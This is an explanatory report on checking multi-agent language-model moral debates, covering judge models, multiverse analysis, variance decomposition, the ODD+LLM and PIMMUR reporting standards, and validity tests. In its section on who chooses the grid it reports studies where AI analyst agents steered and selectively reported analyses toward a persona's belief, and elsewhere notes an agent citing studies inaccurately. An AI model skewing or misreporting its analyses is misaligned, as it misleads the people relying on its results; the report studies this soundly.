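| Two agents' explanations when they gave the same verdict | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Two agents' explanations when they gave different verdicts | 0.27 to 0.32 |

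The first four rows compare two readings of the same explanation. The last two compare different explanations, with the classifier reading both.

Two coders who each picked five of the 48 values at random would have an average overlap of about 0.06, so the classifier clearly detects something that humans also see. But 0.53 is only slightly higher than the overlap between two different agents that gave the same verdict. This level of agreement is enough to compare averages over hundreds of explanations, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen did, but not to support a claim about the values in one speech. If the official classified the Kantian's speeches before and after its switch to B and found one different value, the difference might be noise, because the classifier changes about one value in five when run again on the same text.

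The human check is also small, with one of the two authors coding 100 explanations. Without a second human coder, there is no way to tell whether 0.53 is low or typical of the agreement between two careful readers. The score of 0.64 measures only consistency between runs. If the classifier wrongly found empathy in every speech both times, the score would still be high.

A second classifier helps with this problem. With GPT-5's labels, the agents' values again converged much more in debates that ended in agreement than in those that didn't. But both classifiers might infer values from the verdict, which an explanation usually reveals. An experimenter could test this by deleting the verdict, and any sentence that restates it, before classification.

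### Checking a judge without an answer key

On factual questions, researchers can measure whether a debate helps a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology. Human judges, about half of whom began with a mistaken view of the wider topic, improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after reading a debate. As judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

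Without the answer key, the researchers would have seen only that all three kinds of judge changed some of their answers. Moral questions have no such key, so these changes are all anyone can see. Agreement with public opinion or with other models can't replace a key, for the same reasons as with a panel. A good record on factual debates is some evidence that a judge can follow an argument, but it doesn't show how the judge weighs 500 extra residents against greater poverty.

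The official can still check a judge for particular faults, starting with sensitivity to the order of the texts. One of Soumik's methods is to request each verdict twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Combined with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning, it raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best combination of model and method still agreed with people only 71% of the time. Swapping doesn't work on a round-robin transcript, because later speeches answer earlier ones, so the official would have to rerun the debate with a different first speaker.

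In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. The researchers gave some judges correct beliefs about the topic and others mistaken ones, then let them discuss the debate. Requiring consensus from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, judges in the minority on such panels gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7%.

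In seven-judge panels that mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the judges also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the gain. For a moral panel, the safest approach is to collect the judges' verdicts separately and report any split.

People can check a sample of the verdicts. When the same study combined human judges' separate votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges produced no further gain beyond what they had gained from reading. The official could ask residents of both districts to read some of the transcripts and vote independently. Their votes wouldn't settle which district deserves the barrier, but if they differed widely from the judge's verdicts, the council would have reason not to treat those verdicts as common sense.

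A judge that isn't shown the personas can't favour an argument because it is labelled "Kantian". The official can remove the labels and vote counts, but a speech about rent and insurance will still reveal who is speaking. Having another model rewrite every speech in the same voice would hide more, but that model could also change the arguments.

The official could also count the agents' secret ballots instead of using a judge, as ADEPT does. This removes the judge model's preferences, but the result then depends on the seats and the voting rule.

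### The case for keeping a judge

When votes decide the verdict, answering an objection earns no credit, so a majority can ignore the dissenter. A judge has no assigned theory to defend, so it can look for objections the majority left unanswered. On the flood panel, it could note that B leaves the larger group without a barrier and check whether any of B's supporters explained why that was acceptable.

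A judge's influence is also easier to test than the agents', because the official does not have to run the debate again. The official can save one transcript and give it to five judge models, with the labels removed and the options in different orders. Each judge can give an answer before reading the transcript. If several judges that first favoured A repeatedly choose B after reading it, the arguments become a more plausible explanation for the verdict. The agents' votes are harder to interpret because they combine the model's leaning with the persona prompt.

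This case is strongest for a judge that lists unanswered objections and quotes the relevant speeches. Council members can check that list against the transcript for missed or invented objections, whereas a judge that only names a winner gives them nothing to check.

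## Testing how far a verdict depends on the setup

The flood official can test each part of the setup separately, for example by rewriting a persona prompt, swapping the base model or reversing the speaking order. But the parts can affect one another, so a verdict that stays the same after each separate change may still flip when two changes are made together. The official has to test combinations of changes to find out whether it does.

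### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Social scientists have a method for this, developed to check statistical results. Researchers have to make choices before analysing raw data, such as which cases to exclude and how to code the answers, and several options are often reasonable. One raw data set can therefore become many different data sets, each with its own result. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed this out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and proposed analysing every data set that reasonable choices could produce, which they called a multiverse analysis. They showed that analysing a single data set can be misleading, using the effect of fertility on religious and political attitudes as their example.

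Linde, Sun and colleagues have since extended the method to choices made after data processing, in *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026). Their version has four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for every combination that remains. They applied it to a study of whether news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. Varying six decisions, such as which keywords counted as coverage of China, gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, but in some the margin of uncertainty included zero.

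A list of 144 results is hard to read. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) introduced a graph that makes such a list easier to read. A specification is one combination of choices. The top of the graph shows every specification's result, sorted from smallest to largest, and marks underneath show which options each one used. If the marks for one option cluster at the right, that option tends to go with large results. A final step tests all the specifications jointly. They applied the method to three published findings and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. One of the three was that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. That result depended on choices such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms, and seven choices together produced 1,728 specifications.

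### A grid for the flood debate

The official can build the same kind of grid for the flood panel by listing the choices and marking each as arbitrary or substantive before running anything.

| Choice | Settings | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | The original four seats; a homeowners' representative instead of the care ethicist; a relocation advocate instead of the care ethicist | Substantive, because it changes which interests and arguments the panel hears |
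| Base model | X, Y or Z | Arbitrary, if the official has no moral reason to prefer one |
| Speaking order | Consequentialist first or tenants' representative first | Arbitrary |
| Stopping rule | Three rounds or five | Mostly arbitrary |
| Voting rule | Plurality, instant runoff or Borda | Substantive, because it decides what kind of support counts |

Crossing these settings gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 combinations, or cells. With ten runs per cell, the official gets 1,080 verdicts.

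Counting the same ranked ballots under all three voting rules cuts the number of debates needed from 1,080 to 360. Running each debate for five rounds, with an extra private ballot after round three, covers both stopping rules and cuts the number to 180. The same chance events affect all six verdicts from a debate, so the official should calculate margins of error from 180 debates, not 1,080 verdicts.

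In experiments on moral debates, Zohny changed the seats, Sachdeva and van Nuenen varied the models and the speaking order, and Keshmirian and colleagues varied the models and the makeup of the group. None of these studies crossed seats, models, speaking order, stopping rules and voting rules in one design, though another study may have.

For the flood debate, the official could draw nine short specification curves, one for each combination of panel and voting rule. Each curve would have 12 points, one per cell, showing how often B (protect the poorer district) won. A single curve for all the cells would be hard to interpret because it would mix arbitrary and substantive choices. Within each of the nine curves, the cells differ only in model, order and stopping rule. A steep curve is therefore a warning sign, because only arbitrary choices and chance can have produced it. A difference between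 two curves may be a sensible response to a different panel or a different standard of support.

Ye and colleagues similarly classify claims about simulated societies as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive, depending on which changes they survive. They varied how strongly the initial connections in a simulated social network linked agents who agreed. In the least clustered network, 46% of the weighted interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 54% in the other two. The claim that agents mostly engage with their own side therefore holds only in the two more clustered networks, which makes it scope-limited rather than an artifact of the software. If B won reliably with the original panel but lost whenever the homeowners joined, the official could likewise report B as the verdict of a panel without homeowners.

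A sorted curve rises even when the setup makes no difference. Suppose B's true chance of winning were 50% in all 108 cells, and each cell had its own ten debates. B would still win at least nine times or at most once in about two cells. The official can check how much of a curve's slope chance could explain by shuffling the setup labels among the stored debates and redrawing the curve, repeating this a thousand times, and seeing whether the real curve is steeper than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

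### Dividing up the variance

A curve can suggest which choices matter, and a variance decomposition measures how much each one matters. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the official varies only the model and the speaking order, and runs enough debates to know how often option A (protect the larger district) wins under each combination of the two.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
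| Model 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The variance between cells is the average squared distance from the overall 50%:

(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²)/4 = 0.05

The two models' averages are each 0.2 away from the overall average, so the model contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance between cells. The two orders' averages are each 0.1 away, so the order contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The model therefore explains 80% of that variance and the order 20%.

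These shares are first-order sensitivity indices. For any choice,

first-order index = variance of the averages for its settings / variance between all cells

If each choice shifts the result by the same amount regardless of the other settings, the indices in a complete, evenly weighted grid add up to 1. If they add up to less, the missing share comes from interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another.

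A council usually gets one verdict from one run, so the official should also ask how much that verdict depends on chance. If a win for A counts as 1 and any other verdict as 0, the variance of a single run across all four cells is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because A wins half the time. Within a cell where A wins with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 in the four cells, or 0.20 on average. Chance therefore accounts for 0.20/0.25, or 80%, of the variance of a single run, the model for 16% and the order for 4%.

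The model explains 80% of the variance in A's chances and 16% of the variance in the verdicts of individual runs. An official who reports only the 80% figure may hide how unreliable a single debate is, and reporting only the 16% figure may make the model look unimportant.

The official can reduce the effect of chance by running each setup many times and taking the most common result, but extra runs don't reduce the effect of the model. In this example, with enough runs, A would win a majority in both of model 1's cells and in neither of model 2's, so the verdict would depend on the model but not on the order.

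With only ten runs per cell, chance also distorts the decomposition. In this example, it adds an average of 0.005 each to the variance attributed to the model, the order and their interaction. On average, the official would therefore see an interaction accounting for roughly 8% of the variance between cells, although none exists. Running more debates reduces this error, and the shuffled labels can be used to estimate its likely size.

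### What one-at-a-time tests miss

A cheaper test starts from one baseline setup and changes a single choice at a time. For the flood grid, this takes nine cells instead of 108. The test can fail badly when choices interact, as in this invented example of how often A wins:

| | Consequentialist first | Tenants' representative first |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 80% |
| Model Y | 80% | 20% |

The official starts with model X and the consequentialist speaking first. Switching to model Y leaves A's share at 80%, as does returning to model X and reversing the speaking order. Both tests suggest that the verdict is robust, but changing both settings at once cuts A's share to 20%. This could happen if model Y tends to follow whoever spoke earlier and model X doesn't. Across the full grid, the model, the order and their interaction each explain a third of the variance between cells.

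Interactions of this kind occur in real experiments. Ye and colleagues' persona formats had a large effect on GPT-5.2, but someone who tested them only on DeepSeek would have concluded they were harmless.

Downes and colleagues tested a published simulation of a naming game by changing one detail at a time. In each version, 24 agents repeatedly chose between two letters, earning 100 points when they matched a partner and losing 50 when they didn't. They rebuilt the game from its description and identified six details that another researcher might implement differently, such as how to present an agent's memory. They ran a baseline and seven variants 20 times each and recorded how often the agents settled on the letter M.

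| Version | Share of runs that settled on M |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 |
| Memory as a narrative | 0.45 |
| Memory as structured data | 0.30 |
| Oldest memories first | 0.45 |
| Running total of the score | 0.35 |
| Different pairing of agents | 0.55 |
| Different handling of unreadable answers | 0.35 |
| Model answers as a player | 1.00 |

The last variant omits an instruction in the original paper that had the model answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. Omitting it moved the result from 0.35 to 1.00 and made the agents agree about three times faster. This version isn't a defensible alternative, since the original paper gives the instruction, but it shows what can happen when someone rebuilding a simulation overlooks a detail.

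The other six variants differed from the baseline by amounts that could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove they had no effect. The largest difference was 20 percentage points, which is only 1.3 standard errors with 20 runs per version. Downes and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test interactions. Testing every combination of the six choices, with two settings each, would have taken 64 versions. They used a different model from the original, so the result applies to their reconstruction. The game also involved no moral argument.

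They also tried to predict the outcome by giving single agents invented memories and recording their next choice. In one test, baseline agents leaned towards M and agents answering as players leaned the other way. But in the full game, the baseline settled on M in only about a third of the runs, which could be chance, while the player version settled on M in every run. The flood official therefore can't safely replace the debates with cheaper single-agent tests.

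### Who chooses the grid

Publishing every cell of a multiverse analysis limits selective reporting, but someone still chooses the cells. Two studies from 2026 show how much that person's expectations could matter when a language model does the work, though the AI agents in both studies analysed data rather than debating moral questions.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a data set, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. One data set came from an earlier project in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 found significant evidence of bias. The researchers crossed three data sets with four models and five personas in almost 5,000 runs. One persona described the hypothesis as implausible, and another openly encouraged the agent to search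 for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Changing the model also shifted the conclusions. Excluding the third of runs that a second model judged invalid narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it.

Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect in that study. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief could be enough to shift an analysis. They gave personas opposing views, each stated in one short paragraph, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained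 even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real connection.

The agents' freedom to search may explain the difference between the studies. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The opposing sides began with nearly identical results but diverged as they explored, and their choices of which model to report widened the gap. Reviewers would rarely have caught this, since 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40 reports, 78% were passed by most of the human experts who read them.

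An official who hopes to recommend B could do the same with debate setups and end up with a grid in which every cell looks reasonable. Asking a language model to propose the settings wouldn't make the grid neutral, because the model's persona and the wording of the request could affect its suggestions.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have run. They call it the m-value:

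m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

Suppose the official reports a setup in which B won nine of ten runs, and B did at least that well in only three of the 108 cells, including this one. Then m is 2 × 3/108, or 0.056. The reported setup is one of the most favourable to B, and the council should ask why the official chose it. But the m-value depends on which setups the grid includes, so an official who fills the grid with setups that favour B can make the reported one look typical.

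A grid can also leave out choices that nobody noticed. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses didn't fit the fixed list of choices. It also cites a study of human research teams in which the choices the researchers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. The paper's remedy is to extract choices from the agents' code, including those that the written report never mentions. On the flood panel, that search might turn up a rule that cuts off long speeches or counts an unreadable ballot as an abstention. The variance decomposition can't reveal omitted choices, because it divides only the variance produced by the settings in the grid.

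*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) suggests asking a wider group to help build the grid, since a single team can selectively add or omit combinations. Residents of both districts could propose settings and say which they consider interchangeable. The official should still fix the final list before running the debates. Linde and colleagues recommend this for statistical studies because picking the "important" combinations gives researchers another chance to influence the result.

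### Averages and influential choices

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a multiverse analysis. In *IPMAN*, Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) describe two approaches. One treats the estimates as meaningful in themselves and summarises them, for instance with an average or a count of significant results. The other always interprets an estimate together with the choices that produced it. Linde and colleagues prefer the second, but cite a review in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses took the first.

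In the first example of a variance decomposition, A won 50% of the runs overall, but it didn't win exactly half in any of the four cells. Model 1 usually chose A and model 2 usually didn't. A council that saw only the average might think the panel was undecided, and wouldn't know to ask why the models disagree or whether there is a reason to trust one of them more.

Averages also depend on how finely the official divides the settings. Suppose B wins 90% of debates on model X and 30% on model Y, so its average is 60%. If the official adds three slightly different versions of X, and B also wins 90% of debates on each, the average rises to 78% without adding a new perspective. Sensitivity indices also depend on which settings the official tests. If the official tests only model 1 in the earlier example, the model's index falls to zero and the speaking order explains all the variance between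 cells.

A political science study with 3.6 billion specifications led to a dispute over including poorly justified specifications. Linde and colleagues recount that Ganslmeier and Vlandas counted how often results were significant and concluded that research in their field lacked robustness. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications had little justification, and that the results became more stable when most of these were removed. In their reply, Ganslmeier and Vlandas put more emphasis on finding out which assumptions matter. Del Giudice and Gangestad had already warned that a multiverse analysis without careful selection can become an analytic "black hole", a phrase Balaji and colleagues repeat.

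Even a carefully chosen grid usually gives every setting the same weight, although some settings may deserve more. A model that gets the facts about the two districts wrong shouldn't count as much as one that gets them right. The official can exclude the weaker model for a reason fixed in advance, or give it less weight. In the earlier example, giving model 1 a weight of 90% would raise A's average from 50% to 66%. If two people would choose different weights, the results should include both averages.

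A smooth curve can encourage the related mistake of treating the share of cells a position wins as the probability that it's right. Linde and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability", a phrase they borrow from Hall and colleagues. Winning in 80 of 108 cells doesn't make B 74% likely to be right, because the grid isn't a random sample of moral reasoning and the official decided how many cells each setting would occupy.

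Linde and colleagues suggest using a decision tree to find the influential choices. An algorithm splits the cells by whichever choice best separates high results from low ones, repeats this within each group, and then removes splits that explain little. Because later splits apply only within a group, the tree can show interactions between choices. On a reduced set of 144 hurricane specifications, only one combination of four choices consistently produced negative estimates. In the one-at-a-time example above, the tree would isolate model Y with the tenants' representative speaking first. The official would still have to judge whether that setup was defensible, including whether a fair debate has a fixed speaking order or a fixed model.

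### Cost and shared leanings

A full grid may require more debates than a small council can afford. With four agents per panel and one model call for each speech and ballot, 1,080 separate debates would take 21,600 calls. Counting each stored ballot under all three voting rules reduces this to 7,200. Also using one five-round debate to test both stopping rules reduces it further to 5,040.

If that is still too much, the official can test a random sample of the combinations or vary only a few choices that seem likely to matter. A random sample shows roughly how much the verdicts vary, but it may miss the one combination that reverses the verdict. Varying only a few choices leaves the effects of the others untested. Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. Someone using a panel to find overlooked arguments needs to test less than a council that wants a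 recommendation on where to build.

Running more debates doesn't solve the problem of models that share a leaning. If X, Y and Z all favour poorer districts, B may win in all 108 cells. The curve would then be flat and the variance between cells would be zero, so the sensitivity indices would be undefined.

When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection of analyses with a model from another company, the new m-values ranked the human results in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). They interpret this as a sign that the m-value reflects the question and the data instead of the particular agent. That may be right, but the rankings would also agree if the two models had the same tendencies. Bertran and colleagues caution that AI analysts may share blind spots because of their training.

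The best addition to the flood grid is a model that prefers A when it answers alone, even if the official has to train one. Without such a model, the official can't tell from a flat curve whether the verdict is robust or the models just lean the same way.

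## What to report and how to validate

Nobody else can rerun the flood debate without knowing exactly how the official built it. A description like "Four agents discussed the question for three rounds" leaves out what each agent read before speaking, how the software recognised a vote, and what happened when it couldn't. Researchers who simulate societies have struggled with such gaps for decades, and anyone running a moral panel can use the reporting standard they developed.

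### Agent-based simulation and the ODD protocol

In an agent-based simulation, separate agents respond to their surroundings and to each other, and researchers watch the patterns that arise in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) give the example of a flock of starlings. No bird leads the flock, but a program in which each bird reacts to its neighbours reproduces the flock's movement. Social scientists have used the method since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled segregation.

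Modellers can build such a simulation in almost any way they like, which makes their work hard to check. Larooij and Törnberg write that attempts to replicate these models almost never succeeded, and that some findings were caused by software bugs.

Volker Grimm and colleagues published the ODD protocol in 2006 and revised it in 2010 and 2020. The name stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Authors describe their model under seven headings, always in the same order:

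1. **Purpose:** what the model is for.
2. **Entities and state variables:** what exists in the model and which values describe it.
3. **Process overview:** what happens at each step, and in what order.
4. **Design concepts:** the general principles, such as how agents interact and where chance enters.
5. **Initialization:** the state of the model at the start.
6. **Input data:** any outside data the model uses.
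7. **Submodels:** the full rules or equations behind each process.

The description should be complete enough for a stranger to rebuild the model and get the same results. The fixed headings help readers find information and spot omissions.

The submodels matter most because they specify how the agents behave. In a conventional simulation of the flood panel, a submodel might be the rule "An agent switches to an option if at least two others support it," which any programmer could implement. No such rule exists for a language-model agent, whose vote depends on the prompt the software assembles, the model's random draws and how the software parses the reply.

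### What ODD+LLM adds

Downes and colleagues designed ODD+LLM to cover these steps. It keeps the original headings and adds five blocks. The last column of this table shows an invented entry for the flood panel's Kantian.

| Block | What authors record | Entry for the Kantian |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cognitive architecture | What the agent remembers, what it can do and whose messages it receives | Reads every earlier speech, keeps no private notes, can speak and vote, has no tools |
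| B. Identity | The persona's source, exact wording and layout, and whether it changes | One paragraph by the official, printed in full, the same in every round |
| C. Inference configuration | Exact model version, provider, access dates and sampling settings | Model X, dated version, temperature 0.7, accessed 1–3 September |
| D. Behavioural submodel | How the software builds each prompt and turns the reply into an action | Persona, question, options A to D, then speeches, oldest first. The software takes the letter after "VOTE:", retries twice, then records an abstention. Two of 143 replies needed a retry. |
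| E. Validation | Number of runs, variation between them, robustness checks and comparisons | 50 runs, final vote for B in 34, one prompt layout tested, no human comparison |

Authors fill in block C once for each model role, so the flood panel's summariser needs its own entry. They fill in the main part of block D, which has 15 items, for the call that produces the agents' behaviour. They also list any other calls.

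Block D can decide a verdict, even though it can look like a minor programming detail. Suppose the Kantian writes, "I choose B, although I still see the appeal of C." Software that takes the first option letter records a vote for the poorer district (B), while software that takes the last one records a vote for the lottery (C). Under the second rule, B drops from three of the four votes to two and loses its majority, although the speeches are the same.

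The fallback for unreadable replies matters for the same reason. In their naming game, Downes and colleagues had the software ask again up to three times and then choose at random. Only 127 of about 32,000 calls produced an unreadable reply, so the rule hardly affected their results. But if a council relies on one debate with four votes, a single random vote could decide the verdict.

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026. For each item in the protocol, they judged whether an independent programmer could determine it from the paper and its linked materials. The papers left 77% of the details about how the software built prompts and read replies partly or wholly unspecified. No paper fully specified its main model call. Reporting was worst for what happened after the model replied, where 96% of the details were not fully specified, compared with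 62% for building the prompt.

That standard is strict. It includes the rate of unreadable replies, which is a result of the simulation, so a paper can omit it and still contain enough detail for a close reconstruction. One person did all the scoring, and the sample covered social, economic and political simulations in general. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that ODD+LLM improves reconstruction or measured how much work it creates for authors.

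Even a complete description can't guarantee the same results later, because providers update or withdraw models. None of the 28 papers gave the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the exact build of a model. Downes and colleagues couldn't give it for their own study because their provider doesn't reveal it.

### Reproducibility, robustness and validity

A verdict is reproducible if someone else can rebuild the debate from its description and get similar results. It is robust if it stays the same when arbitrary choices, such as the speaking order, change. It is valid if it supports the claims people base on it. A verdict can be reproducible and robust without being valid. For example, a program that always printed "B" would meet the first two criteria, but the council could not learn anything about flood barriers from it.

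Validity therefore depends on what the council wants from the panel. Larooij and Törnberg use Sargent's term "operational validity", which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They criticise work in which researchers simulate social media to test the effects of a platform's design but check only whether the posts read like real ones. The official would make the same mistake by citing the Kantian's convincing prose as a reason to trust its vote.

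This kind of mistake seems to be common. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers that used language models to simulate human behaviour. Fifteen relied only on subjective validation, and 22 used it as their only primary technique. Subjective validation includes asking researchers, paid online workers or other language models to rate how believable the agents seem, as well as making loose comparisons with familiar social patterns. Most of the papers reported a single run, and none included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary. The review doesn't cover work published after their search in March 2025.

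### The PIMMUR principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes six conditions for using language-model agents to study human groups. Its September 2026 revision reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers. The table gives the percentage of simulations that met each condition, leaving out those with too little information to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | All | Persuasion and debate | Group deliberation |
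|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | 85.4 | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6 | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| Memory | Agents retain and update information between rounds | 83.5 | 87.5 | 80.0 |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't instruct agents to produce the behaviour under study | 46.7 | 5.9 | 52.9 |
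| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7 | 23.5 | 70.6 |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with theories | 36.1 | 38.9 | 47.6 |

Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six conditions. The two debate categories are small, with 18 and 22 simulations, so their percentages are rough.

To see whether violations matter, Zhou and colleagues reran five published experiments with the problems corrected.

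| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the story fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance, in which groups settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading labels | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
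| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass on messages as accurately as possible | The meaning drifted faster |
| Herd effect | Replaced a count of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a social network | Agents chose friends after talking to them, without seeing how many friends they had | Friendships remained about as unevenly distributed |

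According to the abstract, the original effects often vanish or reverse, but most of these figures show effects that weakened. Zhou and colleagues also selected experiments that violated at least one principle, so the results don't show what share of published findings would change. Still, a single sentence in a prompt accounted for much of the belief in fake news, which nobody would notice without reading the prompt.

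In the herd experiment, agents were more likely to change their answers when the prompt stated how many others had chosen each option than when they had to work it out from a discussion. The official should therefore disclose whether the panel's agents see a running vote count. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so the effect on a moral panel could be larger or smaller.

The principle of minimal control doesn't suit moral debates well because it seems to rule out all persona prompts, which may be why debates scored so badly on it. The scores came from six language models, which were more likely than human reviewers to object to assigned personality traits. Zhou and colleagues accept an assigned trait when the study is about people with that trait. The official can therefore tell the Kantian to reject appeals to total benefit, and can then report what a strict Kantian would say.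 But the official can't present the Kantian's resistance to the consequentialist as a finding.

The unawareness condition is harder to meet. Zhou and colleagues gave six recent models only the instructions from the published experiments, and the models identified the experiments' purpose 65.2% of the time. In the original social balance experiment, agents often named social balance theory in their reasoning. Agents debating a famous dilemma might repeat positions they learned from textbooks. The official could show the panel's prompts to the base model and ask it to guess which verdict the designer hopes for. If it usually guesses B, the prompts may contain a hint.

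Realism matters if the official claims that residents or a human committee would reach the same verdict. Zhou and colleagues exempt studies that examine the behavior of machine groups for its own sake, and a panel that only collects arguments doesn't need to resemble a human group either.

### Validity without an agreed right answer

Dave, Truong and colleagues simulate the market for AI benchmarks in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). They test separately whether the simulation is a reasonable laboratory and whether a particular finding holds up. For the flood panel, the first test is whether the agents deliberate in a way worth learning from, and the second is whether B still holds when the setup changes. The sensitivity analysis covers the second, and there are four main ways to attempt the first.

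**Matching human panels.** The official could give several human committees the same facts and options, then compare their verdicts with the simulation's. This is the right test if the council wants to predict what people would decide after discussion. It needs more than one committee, because human groups also disagree. Suppose 70% of human committees would choose B and the rest would choose A. A simulation that reproduced this split perfectly would match a randomly chosen committee

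0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58% of the time. A program that always printed "B" would match it 70% of the time. The official should therefore compare the two distributions of verdicts, and the reasons behind them, instead of counting matches. With ten committees, the standard error of the human figure would be about 14 percentage points, so even this expensive test would give only a rough answer. A close match also wouldn't show that either group was right.

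**Expert review of the arguments.** Zohny suggests that ethicists, clinicians, lawyers and policymakers rate how faithful each persona is to its theory, how realistic its arguments are and how useful the debate is. Experts can also catch errors that make an argument worthless. ADEPT's care ethicist cited two studies to support claims about moral distress and public confidence, and Zohny found the citations inaccurate. Reviewers should come from outside the design team. They should compare the agents' arguments side by side with human-written ones, because a fluent speech can easily seem convincing when read alone.

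Expert review is limited because a specialist in Kant can confirm that a speech is good Kantian reasoning without thinking that Kant was right. Experts who do judge the verdict will bring their own moral theories to it. Reviewers also see only the text, so they can't tell whether the arguments they admire affected the votes.

**Recovering settled cases.** The official could test the panel on cases with an uncontroversial answer, such as whether to give the barrier to the district that pays the larger bribe. This is an easy first check, because a panel that gets these wrong shouldn't advise anyone. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. If a panel gets 20 out of 20 right, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The base model would probably also pass without any debate, because the answers are common in its training data. Invented cases make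 it harder for the model to rely on memory, but a panel that handles bribery well may still handle the conflict between numbers and poverty badly. Some moral views that once seemed settled, such as the acceptance of slavery, were also terribly wrong.

**Response to good and bad reasons.** Rerunning an agent's vote with flaws planted in the arguments shows whether good reasons move the agent more than bad ones. Only this test of the four examines what the debate is supposed to contribute. But an agent can notice every factual error and contradiction and still give poverty the wrong weight against the number of people affected.

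For a panel that advises a council, the most important test should be whether the agents respond to reasons, since there is no reason to hold a debate among agents that ignore the quality of arguments. Expert review complements this test well because it can catch false claims that all the agents accept. Comparison with human panels is essential only if the council wants to know what people would decide. None of these tests can show that B is the right choice, but failing one can be a good reason not to rely on the panel.

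### A one-page disclosure form

The official could put the most important information on one page and attach the full prompts and transcripts. Readers easily miss details outside the main text. In the naming game that Downes and colleagues rebuilt, four of the six details they tested appeared only in the supplementary materials.

The form below is a proposal for moral debates. The second and third columns show how it would look for ADEPT, based on Zohny's paper.

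| Item to disclose | What the ADEPT paper supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the verdict | Exploration, hypothesis generation and education, with no authority over decisions | – |
| Question and options, and who wrote them | Full text of the scenario and all four options, based on English health service guidance and the ethics literature | Tests of other wordings |
| Seats, who chose them and why | Six seats per debate, with a reason for including each persona | A rule for allocating seats, and a list of affected groups left out |
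| Verbatim prompts | Detailed persona summaries, with full files and code in a public repository | The complete prompts in the paper itself |
| Models and settings | OpenAI's o3, May 2025 weights, temperature 0.7 | An exact version identifier and access dates |
| Speaking order and what each agent sees | Opening statements, then rebuttals, with earlier dialogue in each prompt | The order of speakers within each phase |
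| Stopping rule | A ballot after one opening statement and one rebuttal each | Votes before the debate and between phases |
| Voting rule and reading of ballots | One secret vote each, which the software reads from a marked part of the reply | Rules for ties and unreadable ballots |
| Judges, summarisers and classifiers | No judge, a "neutral" summariser, and a first analysis by Gemini 2.5 Pro that a human checked | An independent check of the summary and the analysis |
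| Number of runs | One per panel, with a warning that two debates are too few | Repeated runs |
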